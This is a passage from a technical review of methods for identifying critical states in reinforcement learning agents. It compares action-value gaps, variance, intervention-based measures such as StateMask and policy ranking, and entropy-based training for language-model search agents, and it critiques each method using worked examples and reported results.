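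$$\mathrm{SI}(s) = \mathrm{Var}[G \mid s] - \mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathrm{Var}[G \mid s,a]\big] = \mathrm{Var}_a\big[Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

The first term is the variance of the return $G$ when the agent picks its next action uniformly at random. The second term is the average variance that remains when the action is known. At the traffic light, the return also varies because later lights are random, but that variation is the same after every action and cancels out. The difference is the variance of the action values, which is 0.19 on red and green. A state is critical if its score is in the top tenth.

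Karino and colleagues used critical states to speed up learning. A learning agent has to explore, which means trying actions that don't currently look best. A common method is to take a random action with the same probability in every state. Karino and colleagues instead reduced random actions in critical states, where the agent took the best-looking action at least 95 per cent of the time, and allowed more of them elsewhere, so that total exploration stayed about the same.

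The first test used an 11-by-11 maze with a column of cliffs down the middle and a single gap. After training, the gap had the highest variance of any square. Over 100 runs with each method, the median number of steps needed to learn the shortest path fell from 22,815 to 6,450. An agent that acts at random in the gap will often fall off a cliff before it can learn anything about the far side.

The method also helped in two harder tasks. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a moving bat, agents using the method earned more reward than agents using ordinary exploration, from 50,000 steps until training ended at two million. Variance was high when the bat still had to move to reach the ball. It was low once the bat was certain to hit the ball, so the agent could safely experiment with where to send it. In Walker2d, where a two-legged robot learns to walk, the advantage appeared only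 after about 720,000 steps. A control method that took the best-looking action just as often, but at random times, did worse than the new method from about 740,000 steps on. This supports the view that where the agent explores matters, as well as how much.

It is less clear how precisely the method has to identify critical states. Counting anywhere from 5 to 50 per cent of states as critical made no significant difference in these two tasks. Users therefore don't have to tune the threshold, but if half of all states can count as critical, the benefit may come from a broad distinction between risky and harmless parts of the task.

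Spielberg and Azaria also used criticality to speed up learning in another way. When an agent updates its estimate for a state, it can use its estimate for the next state or for one further ahead. Their algorithm adds up the criticality of the states that follow and uses the estimate for the first state at which the total reaches 1. On the branching roads of Road-Tree, it can therefore pass information directly from one junction to the previous one. It found the best route after about 1,000 episodes, compared with about 6,000 for ordinary Q-learning. But Spielberg and Azaria had marked the junctions as critical by hand, so the experiment shows that knowing which states are important can help, but not whether learned action values can identify them.

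### Empty roads and rare disasters

Suppose a car on Spielberg and Azaria's empty straight road has 20 possible commands. Two of them, the sharp turns, would send it into a wall, with a penalty of one point. The other 18 are equally good. Now suppose an obstacle appears, and ten of the 20 commands would make the car hit it, with the same penalty.

| Situation | Best minus worst | Best minus mean | Best minus second-best | Variance |
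|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road, 2 of 20 commands crash | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Obstacle ahead, 10 of 20 commands crash | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

The difference between the best and worst action values stays the same when the obstacle appears, but the variance nearly triples because more of the commands are bad. The variance cannot exceed 0.25 when all the values lie within one point of each other.

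The same property makes the variance unreliable for finding rare disasters. If one of 100 actions is fatal and worth one point less than the others, the variance is 0.01, so a rule that selects the top tenth of states by variance could easily miss this one. The variance also changes if a designer adds duplicate actions. Three extra copies of "left" on red would lower it from 0.19 to 0.12, while best minus worst would stay at 1.

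Spielberg and Azaria think their weighted variance, which uses the agent's own action probabilities, may be closer to what people mean by a critical state. On the empty road, the weighted variance would be 0.0001 for a driver who turns sharply once in 10,000 steps and 0.09 for one who does so once in ten. This measure helps predict how much an agent's results will vary, but it can't show what a fault or an attacker could do to a careful agent, for the same reason that it didn't reflect the penalty on red.

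### Values of actions the agent never takes

All the unweighted measures depend on the values of bad actions, which a good agent has rarely tried. Suppose the traffic-light agent starts with every action value at zero and updates only the values of actions it takes. It never goes up on red, so the value of going up there stays at zero and doesn't reflect the penalty. On yellow, it always goes left, so the value of going left correctly reaches 0.45 while the other three stay at zero.

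| Light | Learned values (up, left, down, right) | Best minus worst, learned | Best minus worst, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0, 0.45, 0, 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Green | 1.45, 0, 0, 0 | 1.45 | 1 |
| Red | 0, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 |

Yellow now seems as important as red. The gap on yellow exists only because the agent habitually goes left, so the formula for importance is measuring decisiveness here. Random actions during training would correct the values, provided the agent tries every action often enough and the network doesn't later forget what it learned. The maze agents that "unlearned" the danger of the cliffs suggest that such forgetting can happen.

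Estimation errors can create a gap between the best and worst action values even when the agent has tried every action. If four actions are equally good but each estimate has a random error of about 0.1, the gap will be about 0.2 on average. With a hundred equally good actions, it will be about 0.5, because the highest and lowest of a hundred errors are further apart. The variance of the estimates is about 0.01 in both cases. A summary based on the gap may therefore favour states with many actions over states with high stakes.

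Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure may not make sense with many actions, since agents would never consider the worst one. They suggest using the variance instead. They also warn that a poor agent may not recognise the states people would consider important. Its summary would then omit the situations it understands least, which are probably the ones a user most needs to see. One of their suggestions is to combine the importance scores of several agents.

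### Reward scale and recovery

A threshold in units of reward that suits one agent may be useless for another. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the best policy, but it makes the gaps between action values ten times as large and the variance a hundred times as large. The ranking of states for a single agent stays the same. Comparing agents is harder, because their value estimates may be on different scales even in the same environment. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) points this out and rescales each agent's values to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them.

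A gap between action values also depends on how well the agent recovers from a mistake. If a car drifts out of its lane, an agent that can steer back may lose only a second, while one that has never practised this may crash. The same wrong move is then much more important for the less capable agent. With Spielberg and Azaria's basketball players, the choice is more important for the more capable player.

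An agent's action values may also underestimate how easily it can recover. Amitai and Amir imagine two driving agents that disagree about whether to pass a car on the left or the right. Each assigns a low value to the other's choice, but a few steps later both are in the same position ahead of the car, so the choice has had almost no effect.

To fix this, they let both agents act for a few steps from the point of disagreement and compare the final states. The importance of the disagreement is the difference in value between those two states, where a state's value is the sum of both agents' estimates. In a user study, this helped people pick the better agent more reliably than separate summaries based on best minus second-best. The method still depends on learned values at the end of each path, but it no longer relies on an agent's value estimate for an action that agent would never take.

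### States to avoid and states to aim for

A state with a large gap may be one that the agent would avoid if it could. Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022) argue in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that such states often don't show people what an agent is trying to achieve. They propose showing intermediate goals instead, which they call "strategic states".

To find strategic states, the method first computes the most likely path between each pair of states under the agent's policy. It then groups states that are connected by likely paths and, in each group, picks the states that lie on many of the paths leading out of the group. In a grid of four connected rooms, the groups are almost exactly the rooms, and the strategic states are the doorways.

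A doorway usually has a small value gap. If the agent steps back into the room by mistake, it can turn around and lose only two steps, which reduces the final reward by about 2 per cent at a discount factor of 0.99. Karino and colleagues used this point to argue that such bottlenecks are often not critical. A passage between two cliffs is an exception, because the agent must go through it and a wrong step there ends the episode.

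Luss and colleagues illustrate their complaint with a small version of Pac-Man. One policy is rewarded for eating food and penalized for eating the power pill. The best-minus-worst formula selects states where Pac-Man is right beside the pill, because there it makes a large difference whether he eats it or moves away. But nobody would guess from these states that the agent is trying to eat all the food. For a policy that hunts the ghost, the formula selects states where the ghost is close enough to be dangerous.

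The examples support the argument, but Luss and colleagues did not test that argument on people. Their user study, with 32 usable responses, compared strategic states with rules from a decision tree. Participants guessed more accurately whether a policy was eating food or hunting the ghost when they saw strategic states (p = 0.01), and called fewer than 5 per cent of those explanations unclear, compared with more than 25 per cent for the rules. Clips of high-gap states might have done just as well. Someone deciding when to supervise an agent needs to know where its mistakes would be serious, and the doorways would help little with that.

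### Adding a term for the goal

Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, try to include the agent's goal in the measure itself. They want to explain whole runs, so they multiply best minus worst by a second term at each step and average the result over the run:

$$I_\tau = \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau} \Big(\max_{a'} Q^{\pi}(s,a') - \min_{a'} Q^{\pi}(s,a')\Big) \times R(s,a)$$

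Here $\tau$ is the run and $|\tau|$ is its number of steps. One candidate for $R$ is decisiveness, measured as 1 minus the ratio of the entropy to its maximum. Clifford and colleagues reason that a state is less critical if the policy is nearly uniform over several good actions. At the traffic light, this would leave green at 1 but reduce red to 0.21, even though the wrong action on red does as much harm as before.

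The version they prefer uses $|V(s)/V(s_{\text{final}})|$, the expected return from the current state relative to that of the goal state. They tested the candidates on runs that agents had produced throughout training, good and bad. In Acrobot, a jointed arm has to swing its tip up to a certain height as quickly as possible. In LunarLander, a spacecraft has to land within 1,000 steps. The table gives averages for the five runs that each score ranked highest:

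| Second term | Acrobot, steps | LunarLander, reward | LunarLander, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (best minus worst only) | 70.0 | 117 | 1,000 |
| Decisiveness | 73.2 | 121 | 871 |
| Chosen action compared with the average | 70.0 | 188 | 433 |
| Value relative to the goal | 68.8 | 207 | 319 |

Selecting runs by the goal term gave the best results in both tasks, though the difference in Acrobot was tiny. Adding decisiveness made the selection worse in Acrobot and only slightly better in LunarLander.

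We can learn little from these results about which states are important, because a score does well on the test by picking successful runs. Expected return predicts success, so a score that includes it should do well. Clifford and colleagues already knew the reward of every run and could have sorted the runs by reward. The goal term may even hide important states. A lander in trouble could have an expected return near zero, and its state would then score low however much depended on its next action.

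The formula is also odd for Acrobot, where the agent loses a point at each step, so expected returns are negative and approach zero near the goal. As printed, the ratio is therefore larger far from the goal than close to it, which is the opposite of what Clifford and colleagues intend.

Clifford and colleagues also checked their selected runs by blocking the agent's action at each step in turn and letting it continue after a different action. In Acrobot, every change lengthened the run selected with the goal term, while some changes shortened the run selected by best minus worst alone. This confirms that the run selected with the goal term was better. The approach was less informative for fully trained agents, whose runs are nearly all equally good. For those agents, they suggest finding the few most critical states within a single run and testing alternative actions only there.

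## Measuring importance by changing the action

Clifford and colleagues blocked an agent's actions only to check runs they had already selected, but the same procedure can measure importance directly. A researcher replaces the agent's action at some step, lets the episode continue, and compares the return with the return without the replacement. Because this method observes the result of an action instead of predicting it from an action value, it works even for agents that learn no action values and for actions an agent never takes. It requires a simulator that can restore the same state, or an environment predictable enough to replay the episode up to that point.

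### Three choices behind every measure

Anyone who measures importance this way has to decide which action to substitute, who acts afterwards and which outcome to compare. Grushin and colleagues pick actions uniformly at random for $n$ steps in a row, then let the agent's own policy take over again, and compare discounted returns. They call the average loss "true criticality":

$$c(t,n) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[G_t]$$

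Here $\pi'(t,n)$ is a policy that acts at random for $n$ steps from step $t$ and otherwise follows $\pi$. For a single step and an agent that always takes one of the best actions, the formula reduces to best minus mean. At the traffic light, acting at random for 16 steps instead of one raises the score from 0 to 1.16 on yellow, from 0.75 to 1.91 on green and from 0.25 to 1.41 on red. Yellow scores well above zero because the agent will probably meet red and green lights while it is still acting at random. With a large $n$, the score measures the importance of a stretch of time more than that of one choice.

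Substituting the worst action instead would give green and red the same score. Grushin and colleagues decided against this because the action a policy rates lowest may not be a bad one. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023), a shorter account of the work, adds that a policy's ratings may be wrong in exactly the situations where it fails.

Random substitutes can miss rare disastrous actions. Grushin and colleagues run at least ten trials from each moment and stop once the estimate seems precise enough. If one action in 100 is fatal and the others are equally good, ten random substitutes will miss the fatal one about 90 per cent of the time. All ten trials then give the same return, so the estimate looks precise and the procedure stops with an importance estimate of zero.

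The ranking of states by importance also depends on how a researcher summarises the results. Grushin and colleagues compare two states with 21 actions each, where the policy's action earns 100. In the first state, every other action earns −100. In the second, the rewards are spaced evenly from −100 to 100. A random action earns about 190 less than the policy's action on average in the first state and 100 less in the second, but the variance of the rewards is 1,814 in the first and 3,667 in the second. Average loss therefore ranks the first state higher and variance ranks the second higher, while the difference between the best and worst rewards is 200 in both.

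Measured importance depends on which policy acts after the changed action, because a mistake does more harm if the agent is bad at recovering. The same is true of gaps between action values. Letting the best possible policy take over would make importance independent of the agent's skill, but Grushin and colleagues point out that finding such a policy may be infeasible.

A researcher who cares only about penalties would score red as important and green as unimportant, because a missed reward is not a penalty.

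### Two chances to turn

Suppose a car is heading for a cliff and has two chances to turn away. Its policy turns at both, although one turn is enough. If we replace only the first turn with driving straight, the car still turns away at the second chance. If we replace only the second, the car has already turned away. If we replace both, it goes over the cliff and loses a point.

Replacing one action at a time gives both turns a score of zero, even though the car would go over the cliff if both were replaced. The gap between action values is also zero at both turns, because an action value assumes that the agent follows its policy afterwards. These scores correctly show that a single slip would not matter, but they are misleading for someone who wants to know which decisions keep the car safe, or who worries that the steering might jam for several steps.

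Replacing several actions in a row solves the problem if the two chances to turn are close together. If each random action is equally likely to turn the car or keep it driving straight, two random steps starting at the first chance lower the return by 0.25 on average, because the car misses both turns a quarter of the time. But if the chances are fifty steps apart, covering both takes 51 random steps, which would probably cause other problems.

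The alternative is to replace sets of decisions. An episode with 100 decisions has 4,950 pairs and about $10^{30}$ possible sets, so researchers have to sample them. If each decision has a 20 per cent chance of being replaced, an agent with two chances to turn will miss both in about 40 runs in 1,000. An agent with five chances will miss them all in only about one run in 3,000. Replacing more decisions per run would make such runs more common, but it would also cause unrelated failures that make it harder to find what went wrong.

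### Ranking decisions from random sets of replacements

Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, use this kind of sampling. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose a default action, such as repeating the previous action, and a condition for passing, such as earning at least a certain reward.
2. Run the agent many times. Whenever a run reaches a new state, replace the policy's decision there with the default action with a fixed probability, usually 20 per cent. If the run returns to that state, treat it the same way again.
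3. Mark each run as a pass or a fail.
4. For each state, count the passing and failing runs that used the default action there and those that kept the policy's own.
5. Turn the four counts into a score and rank the states by it.

Similar states are treated as identical to keep the number of states manageable. For Atari games, the screen is shrunk to 18 by 14 grey pixels.

The scores come from fault localisation, a way of finding bugs in software. A line of code is suspicious if failing tests run it more often than passing tests do. Pouget and colleagues use four such formulas, including one called Tarantula. With the default action as the suspect, it reads

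$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{f(s)}{f(s) + p(s)}$$

where $f(s)$ is the share of failing runs that used the default action in state $s$ and $p(s)$ is the share of passing runs that did.

In the car example, the default is driving straight on, and states are grouped by distance from the cliff. Every failing run used the default at the first chance to turn, but only 17 per cent of passing runs did, so the score is 1 / 1.17, or about 0.86. The second chance gets the same score. In a state where the choice makes no difference, both shares are 20 per cent and the score is 0.5. Both turns therefore score as important, although neither matters alone.

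(The paper's definitions make the policy's own action the suspect instead. Taken literally, they would give both turns a score of zero and put the important states at the bottom. Since the published rankings work, the program presumably had the labels the right way round.)

To test a ranking, Pouget and colleagues built "pruned" policies, which follow the original policy in the top-ranked states and take the default action everywhere else. The table shows how much of the original policy they had to keep to recover 90 per cent of its performance. CartPole is a pole-balancing task, MiniGrid is a grid world, and the others are Atari games.

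| Environment | States kept, ranked | States kept, random order | Steps following the policy, ranked | Steps following the policy, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| StarGunner | 40% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Phoenix | 30% | 92% | 97% | 92% |

The share of states kept makes the pruning look more drastic than it is. In StarGunner, the pruned policy keeps 40 per cent of the states but follows the original policy in 99 per cent of its steps, because the states it drops rarely occur. Pruned policies recovered 90 per cent of performance in 17 of the 23 Atari games, and in 13 of those they followed the original in more than 80 per cent of steps. In Phoenix, a random order needed fewer steps than the ranking did. Pouget and colleagues also report the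 best of their four formulas at each point, which makes the ranking look better.

In the other six games, pruned policies never reached 90 per cent. One reason is that they take the default action in any state that didn't come up during the ranking. In Boxing, three quarters of the states they visited hadn't come up.

The results for CartPole and Pong are much better evidence that a minority of decisions accounts for most of the performance, but they depend on the default action that replaces the policy's choice. When the default was a random action instead of a repeat of the previous one, the share of steps that had to follow the policy rose from 42 to 96 per cent in Pong and from 54 to 95 per cent in Breakout. Three games that had reached 90 per cent no longer did. Pouget and colleagues conclude that the default action doesn't affect their findings. The difference was small in most games,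 but in these, whether the policy looks simple depends on the default.

In *Causal policy ranking*, McNamee and Chockler (2021) replace the fault-localisation score with the difference in expected return between the agent's action and a random one at a single step. In 20 grid worlds with lava, pruned policies based on this score did about as well as those based on fault localisation. By definition, the score misses redundant decisions like the two turns, and they leave combinations of decisions to future work. Their result doesn't show that such combinations are rare, because they seem to have estimated the score from runs with several replacements.

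### Predicting the outcome without intervening

Looking for important steps in recordings avoids the computation needed to run an agent thousands of times. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues) trains a model to predict an episode's final reward from its states and actions. The model's last layer is a linear regression with one weight for each time step, and steps with large weights count as important. In the basic version, the weights are the same for every episode, so a given time step, such as the twentieth, gets the same importance in all of them.

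Recordings contain no information about actions the agent never took. The traffic-light agent never goes up on red, so the penalty would never appear in the data, and the agent's reward would depend only on how many green lights it met. A model could predict that reward perfectly from data that contain no sign that red is dangerous.

Steps that predict the outcome may also come too late to change it. In a lost game of Pong, the method highlights the last few steps, in which the agent misses the ball. Guo and colleagues say it missed because it was out of position. If so, the decisions that mattered came earlier, when the agent could still have reached the ball.

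They do intervene to test their explanations. They take the steps with the highest scores, find the longest unbroken sequence among them, and replay the episode up to that point. The agent then acts at random for the length of the sequence and follows its policy to the end. The fidelity score is

$$\ln p_l - \ln p_d$$

where $p_l$ is the length of the sequence as a share of the episode and $p_d$ is the change in reward as a share of the largest possible change. Lower is better. Randomising 5 per cent of an episode and changing the reward by half the maximum gives −2.30, while randomising 20 per cent and changing it by 80 per cent gives −1.39.

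This test suits games in which the critical steps come in a block. If the car's two turns are far apart, a method that correctly ranks both turns highest will score badly, because the test randomises only one of them and the reward stays the same.

### Learning where random actions do no harm

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, train a second network, the mask, to interfere with an agent without affecting its results. In each state, the mask either lets the agent act or replaces its action with a different one chosen at random. The states where the mask leaves the agent alone are the important ones. Training treats the agent as a fixed part of the environment and minimises the difference in expected total reward:

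$$\min \left|\,\eta_{\text{masked}} - \eta_{\text{original}}\,\right|$$

A mask that never randomises an action would satisfy this objective perfectly, so Cheng and colleagues add a bonus for randomising more steps. With a small bonus, a mask for the traffic-light agent would randomise the agent's actions on yellow and leave them unchanged on green and red.

Because the mask affects many steps in the same episode, it must account for redundancy. It can change either of the car's turns, but not both. The choice is arbitrary, so one turn will look important and the other unimportant, even though they play the same role.

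Across ten games, masking changed the agents' total reward by an average of 5.2 per cent, ranging from zero in CartPole to 15 per cent in the card game DouDizhu. These figures are hard to interpret alone because the weight on the bonus was zero in five of the games, including CartPole, so a mask that did nothing would have had no error.

The attacks on the agents are more informative. Cheng and colleagues randomised the agent's actions at the 10 per cent of steps that each method rated most important, then measured how many percentage points its win rate fell. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a simulated robot has to run past an opponent.

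| Method for choosing steps | Pong | You-Shall-Not-Pass | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateMask | 84.9 | 35.9 | 83.0 |
| EDGE | 63.0 | 2.6 | 70.0 |
| Best action value minus average | 36.2 | 28.9 | 72.0 |
| Expected return of the state | 0.4 | 14.8 | 77.3 |

The mask found the most damaging steps in all three. Randomising 30 per cent of steps lowered the winning rate in StarCraft II by 97 points with every method, so a comparison like this is useful only when the attacker changes few steps. Cheng and colleagues attribute the method in the last row to Amir and Amir and to Huang and colleagues, but both groups used differences between action values. The method's failure in Pong is unsurprising because a state can have a high expected return whatever the agent does there.

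One fault of the method is that it compares total rewards. If the agent plays one step well and another badly, randomising both may leave the total unchanged, and the mask would mark both as safe to randomise. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such states.

### Testing a policy where its decisions could be unsafe

In *Test Where Decisions Matter* (2024), Pranger, Chockler and colleagues calculate the consequences of each action from a model of the environment instead of running the agent. The model has to list every state and the probability of each transition. For each action in a state, they work out the probability of staying safe if every later action is the safest one available. A state's importance is the largest difference in this probability between any two of its actions.

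The next step is to look up what the policy does in the top-ranked states, delete the other actions there from the model, and recalculate the ranking. In the car example, the top-ranked state is the second chance to turn, after the car has missed the first. If the policy turns there, the car is safe and the first chance stays unimportant. If the policy drives on, that state leads straight over the cliff in the updated model, so the first chance becomes important in the next round. The method handles redundancy by working backwards, without trying combinations. It also covers states that the agent would not reach in an ordinary run.

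After each round of lookups, the method calculates the highest and lowest probability of staying safe that are still possible given the decisions looked up so far. A state is provably safe if the lowest probability meets the required level. In a grid world with lava and slippery tiles, 33 lookups were enough to classify all 196 states, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. Looking up states in random order required checking nearly all of them. The method was also tested in a drone simulation with 25,517 states, on policies that other researchers had designed to be safe. In the two strongest winds, it found 15 and 775 states where the policy was unsafe although safe behaviour was possible.

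The guarantee depends on an accurate model, which few large environments have. For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group, so they could miss unsafe decisions. The method also works only for deterministic policies. Such a policy has zero entropy in every state, so the testers couldn't have used entropy to choose which states to test.

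### Does decisiveness predict the measured loss?

None of these researchers' main comparisons includes policy entropy. Pouget and colleagues compare their ranking with visit frequency and a random order, and Pranger and colleagues compare theirs with random selection. Guo and colleagues compare their method, EDGE, with other ways of explaining a reward predictor, and Cheng and colleagues compare theirs with EDGE and two value-based measures. Action probabilities have had a small role in such comparisons. Grushin and colleagues report that, in a limited set of tests, EDGE outperformed Lin and colleagues' score, which is the highest action probability minus the lowest.

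Grushin and colleagues' experiments come closest to testing decisiveness directly. They wanted a signal that is quick to compute and rises with the true criticality. For an A3C agent, which learns a policy directly, they took the logarithm of the highest action probability minus the logarithm of the lowest. For an APE-X agent, which learns action values, they took the best value minus the worst. They measured the true criticality at 1,000 moments for each agent in two Atari games, Pong and the shooting game Beamrider, which took about a week of computing.

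Earlier tests, including Lin and colleagues' attacks, intervened only at moments when a score was high, which can reveal false alarms but not important moments with low scores. Grushin and colleagues instead picked half their moments at random and the other half to cover the whole range of the signal.

In Beamrider, a single random action had little effect on the A3C agent unless the difference in log probabilities was above 5. With 16 random actions, the loss was noticeable even at a difference of 1. In Pong, the loss did not rise steadily with the difference, which seemed to understate the importance of moments where it was between 4 and 8. Grushin and colleagues describe the relationship as noisy and weak, even though the Pong agent scored between 20 and 21 out of 21. An agent can therefore play almost perfectly even when its action probabilities are a poor guide to how much harm a mistake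 would do.

These results don't apply directly to entropy, because the signal depends on the least likely action. If the traffic-light agent gives each action it avoids a probability of 1 per cent, the signal is 4.6 on yellow and green and 3.5 on red. Yellow still wrongly looks important. Red looks unimportant when low entropy is used as the sign of importance, but not when this signal is used.

Grushin and colleagues make a noisy signal usable by converting it into a "safety margin", the number of random actions an agent can take before its loss is likely to exceed a chosen tolerance. They set the margin so that the loss should stay within the tolerance about 95 per cent of the time. For the A3C agent in Beamrider, with a tolerance of one unit of discounted reward, the margin averaged 9.2 steps over whole games and 2.5 steps just before the agent lost its ship.

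In 47 per cent of these losses, the signal just beforehand was in the top 5 per cent of all values. This suggests that a person who supervised the agent only when the signal was that high might prevent many losses. It is weaker evidence that the signal measures importance, because when an agent is about to destroy itself, replacing its action with a random one does little harm and may help, so the true criticality is low. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that the signal is high because the agent has learned to be decisive in similar situations where its usual action works.

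### Situations the agent would never meet

A common objection to substituting random actions is that it puts the agent in situations it would never reach on its own. A competent driver doesn't swerve at random on a motorway, so the result of swerving may seem irrelevant to understanding how that driver drives.

The agent may also behave strangely after the random actions end. In Pong, the APE-X agent sometimes went on to lose a second point, and 16 random actions could do more damage than 32. In such cases, part of the measured loss comes from the agent's poor play in unfamiliar positions, not from the action the researchers replaced.

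Replacing an agent's action with a random one can lead the agent into states it wouldn't have chosen. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the measurement. An engineer worried about a broken actuator or an attacker needs to know how the agent copes with such states. Pouget and colleagues count it as an advantage that their runs reach unfamiliar states, because people can then see which decisions matter there. For explaining ordinary behaviour, a realistic default, such as continuing in the same direction, is better than a random action, although it doesn't show how dangerous swerving would be.

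Drawing the substitute action from the agent's own policy keeps the agent closest to its normal behaviour. Researchers do this when they resample a language model's output. With this method, however, the red light would score zero, as it does with Spielberg and Azaria's weighted variance. For a greedy agent, the substitute would always be the original action, so no state would appear to matter.

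## Language-model agents: high entropy as the sign of importance

Researchers who study language-model agents usually measure the effect of a step by having the model write it again. By that standard, a step can matter only if the model might have written something else, so several recent papers treat high entropy as the sign of a critical state. Shen, Zhang and colleagues argue in *CARL* (2026) that people hesitate over decisions that affect the outcome and make the rest by reflex, and they expect high entropy to mark a model's important decisions in the same way. Huang and colleagues' definition would exclude these high-entropy states.

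### Token entropy and action entropy

Token entropy is the entropy of a language model's distribution over the next token. It is a property of the position, so the same token can be drawn from a high-entropy distribution in one place and a low-entropy distribution in another.

For an agent that uses tools, a single token is often too small a unit. A search agent's action is a whole search query or a summary of a web page, and there are infinitely many possible queries. Shen and colleagues therefore estimate the entropy from $N$ sampled actions $Y_1, \dots, Y_N$:

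$$H(s) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|Y_i|}\,\ln \pi(Y_i \mid s)$$

Dividing by the length $|Y_i|$ keeps long actions from looking uncertain just because they are long. But the result is the model's average uncertainty per token, which can differ a lot from its uncertainty about which action to take. Suppose a model chooses between two equally likely queries that differ only in their first token. The entropy of the choice is 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 0.17 if the queries are four tokens long and 0.035 if they are twenty tokens long.

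Action entropy also counts two wordings of the same query as different actions. This is the duplicate-action problem again, and it is much worse in language, where nearly everything can be said in many ways.

### Forking tokens

The idea that high entropy marks the important steps owes much to Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. They had the model Qwen3-8B solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and computed the entropy at more than a million positions in its reasoning. About half the positions had an entropy below 0.01 nats. A fifth were above 0.672 nats, slightly less than the entropy of a fair coin toss.

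The tokens with the highest average entropy were words such as "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose", which begin a new step or change direction. Those with the lowest were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. Wang, Yu and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens", because different choices there lead to different lines of reasoning. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) describes a similar pattern in question answering, in which entropy spikes where the model settles on Britain as the subject and again where it picks a name.

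They attribute the pattern to pretraining on text and to the need for readable output, which together determine most of the words. This is one reason low entropy is of little use for finding critical states in a language model. When half of all positions have almost no entropy, a low-entropy threshold mostly selects the middles of words and formulas.

To test whether the forks matter, they changed the temperature separately at positions with entropy above and below 0.672 nats. Lowering it hurt accuracy much more at the high-entropy positions. Raising it did more damage at the low-entropy positions, where it could turn the output into nonsense.

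The first result is partly expected, since lowering the temperature changes almost nothing where one token already has nearly all the probability. The second is hard to reconcile with the idea that only forks matter. If random choices at low-entropy positions produce nonsense, a wrong token there can do a great deal of harm. There are also four times as many low-entropy positions, so a higher temperature has more chances to introduce an error. By the best-minus-worst measure, many of these positions would be important, and the model is right to be decisive there.

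Their best-known result comes from training three models with DAPO on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They trained each model once using all tokens and once using only the 20% with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Trained on all tokens | Trained on the top fifth by entropy |
|---|---|---|
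| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% |

The largest gain was 11 points, for the largest model on the 2025 AIME problems. There are only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to about three more solved. Training the 8B model on only the other four fifths of the tokens gave clearly worse results than training it on all of them.

This is good evidence that training has most of its effect at the forks, but that is partly a result of how updates are calculated. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, point out that an update changes the score of the sampled token in proportion to one minus its probability. With two options at 99 and 1 per cent, that factor averages 0.02, compared with 0.5 at an even split. A model therefore can't learn much from a choice it nearly always makes the same way, even if a lot depends on that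 choice.

He and colleagues also trained a model separately on four groups of tokens: high-entropy and low-entropy tokens from successful attempts, and the same two groups from failed ones. For successful attempts, training on low-entropy tokens took 5.5 times as many steps as training on high-entropy tokens to reach the same average accuracy. The low-entropy tokens helped early on, but the gains soon levelled off.

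### Choosing where a search agent should practise

Shen and colleagues extend the idea from tokens to the actions of agents. Their agents search an encyclopedia, open and read pages, and answer questions. For example, to find where Ruth Scurr's husband graduated, an agent must first identify him and then look up his education. A badly chosen query at either step can keep it from finding the answer.

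They define the criticality of a state as the standard deviation of the final reward when the agent samples its action there from its own policy and acts greedily afterwards:

$$C(s) = \mathrm{std}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[R(s,a)\big]$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward at the end of the episode. They measured this in 294 states from 70 questions. In over half of them, sampling a different action had almost no effect on the reward. In about 10 per cent of the states, the standard deviation was above 0.4. States before a search or a page visit tended to be more critical than states before reading or answering, and early states tended to be more critical than late ones.

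High-criticality states also had higher action entropy (p = 0.002). The size of the difference, measured by Cliff's delta, was 0.42. Ignoring ties, if we pick one state of each kind at random, the high-criticality state has the higher entropy about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The p-value may be somewhat too small, because several states came from each question and the test treats states as independent.

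Measuring criticality takes many extra runs, so the training algorithm, CARL, uses entropy in its place. It works as follows:

1. Run the agent on a question one or more times from the start.
2. For each state, divide the number of actions already sampled there by the action entropy. Return to the state with the lowest result, sample another action and run the episode to the end.
3. Repeat until there are enough runs. They form a tree that branches where the agent tried several actions.
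4. Estimate each state's expected reward by averaging over its branches, and credit each action with the change in expected reward it brings.
5. Update the policy only on actions from states where the agent tried more than one.

A state with an entropy of 0.6 thus gets about three times as many samples as one with an entropy of 0.2. The usual alternative, GRPO, runs every attempt from the start and gives all the actions in an attempt the same credit.

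The next table compares the two methods. Accuracy is an average over seven sets of questions, with another language model as the judge. The last two columns show how many actions per question each method used for updates.

| Agent | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, CARL | Actions updated, GRPO | Actions updated, CARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model, up to 32 actions | 32.5% | 33.2% | 32.9 | 32.0 |
| 7B model, up to 32 actions | 48.3% | 50.5% | 55.3 | 31.2 |
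| 4B reasoning model, up to 10 actions | 59.5% | 60.5% | 80.9 | 32.0 |
| 4B reasoning model, up to 32 actions | 59.7% | 61.9% | 115.2 | 32.0 |

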